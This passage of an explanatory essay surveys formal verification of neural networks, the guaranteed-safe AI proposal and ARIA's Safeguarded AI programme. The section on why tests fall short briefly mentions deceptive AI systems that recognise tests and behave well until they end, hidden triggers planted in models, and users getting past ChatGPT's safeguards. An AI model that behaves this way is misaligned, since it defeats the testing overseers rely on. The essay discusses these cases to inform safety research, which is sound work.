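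Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong or that lacked its counterexample, though the winner gave only one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This problem set would rarely expose a false proof, because its designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. ACT's result may still be a real advance, but the tool gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

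No verifier can yet handle a whole language model of even modest size, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, one layer at a time. They examined the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate a layer and make its activity understandable. For inputs close to a given sentence and its paraphrases, they bounded how much the imitation could differ from the original layer. The bounds were larger in later layers. Direct searches for inputs that cause large differences also found larger ones there, so the increase wasn't only due to a weakness of the verifier. A proof that used these imitations to explain GPT-2 would have to allow for all of these differences.

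### How much a stronger prover would help

Some of these problems suit the systems described in earlier sections. Agents can already write proofs with millions of lines, and a kernel can check them. The competition's organizers already test each reported counterexample by running the network on it. Eventually they also want verifiers to output a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds, which would expose false reports. Agents could also look for better proof strategies. Gross and colleagues tried 102, most of them combinations of a few tricks they had devised by hand, and an agent could try far more.

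But a stronger prover can't find a shorter proof if none exists. If the only way to prove the accuracy of a model that finds the largest number in a list were to run it on every input, a computer a billion times as fast could handle lists of about nine numbers instead of four.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* helps show when a short proof exists, using the example of a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". Someone could prove this by checking all 256 input combinations. But the proof can be one sentence, because the lower half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the upper half, and the last gate outputs "true" if either half does. A circuit with randomly chosen gates might also always output "true", and then there might be no better proof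 than checking every combination.

Large trained networks probably contain some of both. ARC considers provable guarantees for them unworkable in the long run, because a proof must rule out every harmful interaction between parts of the network, even unrelated parts. It is often very hard to prove that things are unrelated. For example, about a tenth of the known digits of π are zeros, as one would expect if the digits were random, but mathematicians have not proved that this continues forever.

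ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. These assume that parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection, so for the 100 errors above, the estimate would be about 10 instead of 100. For the model that finds the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But such an estimate can be wrong if there is a connection nobody noticed, such as a hidden trigger planted during training.

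ARC's argument is persuasive about proofs that treat every leftover error as noise, but it doesn't establish how much of a large network is noise. Even in their tiny model, Gross and colleagues could not find a computationally efficient way to bound the copying step, and they suspect this is partly because they don't fully understand that step. A better prover, or a better theory of networks, might reveal structure that people have missed.

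Another option is to train networks so that short proofs exist. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) moves in this direction by building small circuits designed for checking, after attempts to find checkable mechanisms in trained models failed. Ladner and Althoff trained an imitation of one GPT-2 layer with verification in mind, which reduced the proven bound on its error by about 90%.

This kind of training can greatly reduce a whole network's accuracy. One problem set in Ladner and colleagues' competition uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. A classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. For a classifier of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

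## The guaranteed-safe AI proposal and its critics

Nobody can yet prove how a large network will behave, but a safety guarantee might not require such a proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose checking what the network produces instead of explaining the network itself. An AI system might design a controller for a machine or suggest an action, and people would use the result only if it came with strong evidence, ideally a formal proof, that it is safe. The co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Christian Szegedy, who worked on DeepHOL.

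### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Ordinary software verification usually relates a program's inputs to its outputs. For example, it could prove that a drone's software never commands the motors to exceed a certain speed. A world model makes it possible to specify outcomes, such as the drone never hitting anyone.

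The certificate can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than perfect safety, or estimate that limit by a method that becomes exact with enough computation. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. They grade the options for each part of the proposal by how much safety each option would provide if it worked.

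| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people made | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
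| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical law | Formal logic with learned components for human concepts | Fuzzing based on inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
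| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which can be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider level 8 the minimum for a verifier that gives strong guarantees. Formal proofs don't need to reach level 10, because people only have to understand the program that checks them, which can be a few hundred lines long.

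A high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another. Claude's no-crash proofs would rate level 9 for the verifier but only level 3 for the specification, which is precise but narrow. A level-9 proof about a black-box simulator would show only what happens in the simulator.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of possible human behaviour and proving safety for all of it, instead of predicting what someone will do. If a car needs two seconds to stop and the model lets a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, the proof must cover every position the pedestrian could reach, up to 6 metres away. This needs no theory of human psychology, but on a crowded street the car might not be able to move at all.

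### Why tests might not be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot establish that a powerful AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. If someone has planted a hidden trigger in a model, testers may have no practical way to find it. A deceptive system could also recognize a test and behave well until it was over.

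Even honest systems need extensive testing. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. This is optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of passing the test. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. The result would also apply only to similar conditions, which could change if other drivers became more aggressive once they were used to the cars.

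A proof covers every case in the model, including the rare ones. But someone still has to show that the model fits the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that acts once a second for a day, n is 86,400. To be 99% sure of the guarantee, engineers would need ε to be below about one in 8.6 million. They could justify that number only with evidence about the real world, much of which would have to come from tests.

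Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. They also argue that any AI capable of carrying out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because an AI system needs to predict the results of only one harmful plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

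### Who would write the proofs?

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do most of the work of proving properties of software. Without that help, the proposal could have seemed hopeless, because proving even simple properties took so much expert work in 2024. Their paper outlined a training loop in which one model translates mathematical texts into formal statements and another tries to prove them, and each proof becomes new training data. AlphaProof followed much the same pattern, using 80 million translated statements.

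They also hoped that the prover itself would be safe, because its knowledge would be limited to mathematics and computer science and it could only add proofs to a library. But much of the large-scale verification in 2026 has come from general models such as Claude, which have broad knowledge of the world and can run other programs. A kernel can still check their proofs, but a general agent can do harm in ways unrelated to the proof, so the argument that the prover is safe because it is isolated no longer applies.

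The prediction about cost has held up well. Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries would once have taken experts many years. Dalrymple and colleagues also expected costs to fall further, because the same specifications and methods could serve for each new AI system, whereas testing has to start again. That depends on how much of a proof remains valid after an update, and the no-crash proofs are weak on this point.

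### Tegmark and Omohundro's version

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, also co-authors, had proposed a more ambitious version in 2023. They want to prove from the laws of physics that harm can't occur. This corresponds to level 4 for the world model, where each simplified model comes with a proof that it doesn't leave out anything physics allows.

The plan starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would build simple sensors, memory devices and processors with proofs that they meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of their parts. Where possible, ordinary code would replace neural networks. AI could write this code directly or extract it from what a trained network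 had learned.

Some of the goals are fairly modest, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials or an AI chip that stops working outside a permitted area. Others are DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and sensors that erase their secret keys if opened.

Critics object that nobody could simulate such devices atom by atom. Supporters answer that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, the total energy

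E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight moves. One line of algebra covers an infinite future.

Such a quantity is hard to find for a complicated system, and may not exist. Supporters say with good reason that physicists know the laws governing everyday matter extremely well, but engineers rarely derive their models from those laws alone. For example, they measure how strong a steel beam is and use the result in a simpler model. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would require a proof connecting the physical laws to such simpler models, and progress in proving things about software has not supplied one.

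### An example: keeping a power grid stable

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes a similar kind of certificate for machines with neural controllers. To show that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, AI would search for a mathematical object whose existence implies stability, since finding a direct proof might be hopeless. A small trusted program would then check the object.

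Suppose a neural network helps to keep a grid's frequency at 50 hertz. Once a second it reads the deviation x and tells a large battery to supply or absorb power, which changes the frequency by N(x). Changes in supply and demand add a disturbance w. The world model is

next x = x + N(x) + w, where w is between −0.05 and 0.05

The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. An obvious way to prove this is to show that if x is within those limits now, it will be within them a second later, but that step might be false. If the network trained mostly on small deviations, it might react badly at 0.48 and increase the deviation.

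The prover therefore looks for a narrower band that the grid never leaves, such as −0.2 to 0.2. It has to prove three things:

1. The grid starts inside the band.
2. The whole band lies within the limits of the specification.
3. Whenever x is in the band, x + N(x) is between −0.15 and 0.15.

The disturbance adds at most 0.05, so the next x is in the band too, and by induction the grid stays there forever. The band is the certificate, an inductive invariant like the one for the counter that never reaches 7. Point 3 concerns a network with a single input, and existing network verifiers can easily check it. A controller for a real grid would have far more inputs.

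| Step | What a learned system can do | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Propose equations and fit them to past data | The limit of 0.05 and good reasons to believe it |
| Specification | Suggest rules and look for gaps in them | The limit of 0.5, and a decision on acceptable risk |
| Certificate | Find the band and prove the three points | A checker they trust |
| Operation | Write and verify a program that watches for unexpected disturbances | Reliable sensors and a backup controller |

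If a large power station fails and w is −0.4 for one second, the deviation can reach −0.55, which violates the specification. The proof is still correct because it did not cover a disturbance that large.

The engineers could raise the limit on w to 0.4. The controller would then have to reduce a deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 hertz in one second. That correction is 0.4 hertz, up from 0.05, so the battery would need about eight times as much power. The engineers can use a prover to check whether a given battery is enough, but they still have to decide which failures to prepare for.

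If the disturbances are random and have no firm limit, the certificate can bound a probability instead. The certificate is then a function V of the grid's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. If V starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1%. This bound also depends on how well the model describes the disturbances.

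Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking during operation whether the world still matches the model. If it doesn't, a backup controller takes over, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a grid or a moving car. Such a monitor would work well if disturbances slowly grew from 0.05 to 0.06. It would help less with the power station, because the frequency would already be outside the limit by the time the monitor detected the problem.

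### Models and the world

Critics consider this gap between model and world the central weakness of the proposal. They cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but the verification did not cover the physical landing or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

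Supporters reply that people already trust their lives to engineering models. Engineers design bridges with equations, safety rules and tables of material strengths, and they know when these apply, and bridges rarely collapse. If an AI system designed a bridge, a prover could check that the design followed every rule, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

This is a good defence of models, but bridge rules are reliable because engineers have learned from more than a century of failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and some of its failures might be too serious to learn from in this way.

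The 2026 results strengthen the supporters' case as it applies to software. People designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction should do, so a model of it can be very accurate. Claude's proofs and AlphaProof Code's work on Signal both rely on this. Neither project provides evidence that anyone can model a street, a hospital or a power grid as accurately.

### Biology and people

Critics argue that for many of the most serious risks, scientists have neither the models nor the data to put into them. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated. In 2024, scientists published a 1.4-petabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. A proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people would seem to need far more modeling and data than these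 projects produced.

Supporters say critics have chosen an unnecessarily hard problem. A DNA synthesizer could compare each order with a list of known pathogens and refuse any match. The proof would then be about the comparison program and the machine it controls, and would not require simulating a human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe both ideas. They mention synthesizers that cannot make "certain pathogens", and elsewhere they imagine an AI that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. The supporters' reply works for the first idea, and software proofs that are easier to produce make that idea more practical. But a list of known pathogens can't protect against a new one. The second idea would cover new pathogens, but it needs the biological knowledge that critics say is missing, and better provers don't supply that knowledge.

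The same problem arises for what an AI system says. Whether a chatbot's answer causes harm can depend on who reads it, what they believe and whom they send it to. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this and suggest requiring instead that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to find out what the network believes, and people would still have to define "harmful".

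The problem of modeling an AI agent's environment can arise even when everything involved is software. Suppose an agent sends ordinary requests to a database on another computer, and some sequence of them triggers an unknown bug. To prove that the agent is harmless, the verifier would need a model of that database and of every other program the agent could reach. It is much easier to prove that the database withstands any sequence of requests. Current provers are useful for this second kind of proof, which makes potential targets safer without proving anything about the agent.

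### Why no drone comes with such a proof

Critics also point out that no machine on the market comes with a proof of this kind. A proof that its drones would never hurt anyone would give a manufacturer an enormous advantage, so one would expect at least a few examples if such proofs were practical.

Supporters blame the cost of expert labour and a long habit of careless programming. The closest example is HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. As Ammann (2026) recounts in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, it produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break into, for aircraft including a manned helicopter. However, the proofs were about the helicopter's software and did not show that the helicopter could never crash.

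In 2024, some supporters expected AI to match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. They were right, which removes much of the argument that verifying software costs too much. Physical machines will now test whether expert labour was the main obstacle to verifying them too. If it was, proofs about whole drones should start to appear over the next few years, but cheaper provers will change little if the main obstacle was the lack of good physical models.

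Critics had also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications, and the evidence for this is mixed. Agents have copied much of Python's interpreter into Lean and found many flaws in CLEVER's specifications, a use that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested. But the agent that wrote the specifications for Signal's code still needed human guidance. Deciding what a specification should require is a different kind of problem, because it can involve choosing between competing interests.

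Another objection concerns proofs that pass from one organisation to another. Anyone can check a proof about a machine, but a buyer also has to know that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof. The delivered machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. With a chatbot on a company's servers, users can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that reveals tampering. Ammann treats this as an open problem, and the software proofs of 2026 do not solve it.

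### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme of work on these ideas since mid-2024. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, has since taken over. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's output through only after verifying it. The work had three strands:

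- Tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory alone.
- Machine learning to produce AI systems that could use these tools. ARIA planned to give a single grant of £18 million to one non-profit organisation.
- Applications in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams worked on this strand.

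ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon provide many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy, so ARIA moved the money to the tools instead.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of the applications strand but let the existing projects finish. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. The plan assumed that developers might keep high-risk models off the open market, and ARIA concluded that they had not. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

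ARIA made these decisions because of the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, so they are not evidence that the mathematics failed. But the best-known attempt to build a gatekeeper changed course before anyone could find out whether one would work for powerful AI.

Since May 2026, the programme has focused on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and on using such proofs for cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight security projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under Ammann's call for proposals, teams would work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers would test the results of each one. The call listed operating systems, browsers and proof checkers themselves as possible targets.

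More projects may follow, since ARIA now accepts applications at any time and reviews them every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a cut-off at the end of October 2026.

As of late 2026, the programme is still mostly at the building stage. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theory projects as closed and others as active. The results ARIA describes include work on the supply of medicines by a team from the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its supply chains, and is now working with companies to test AI systems based on those models.
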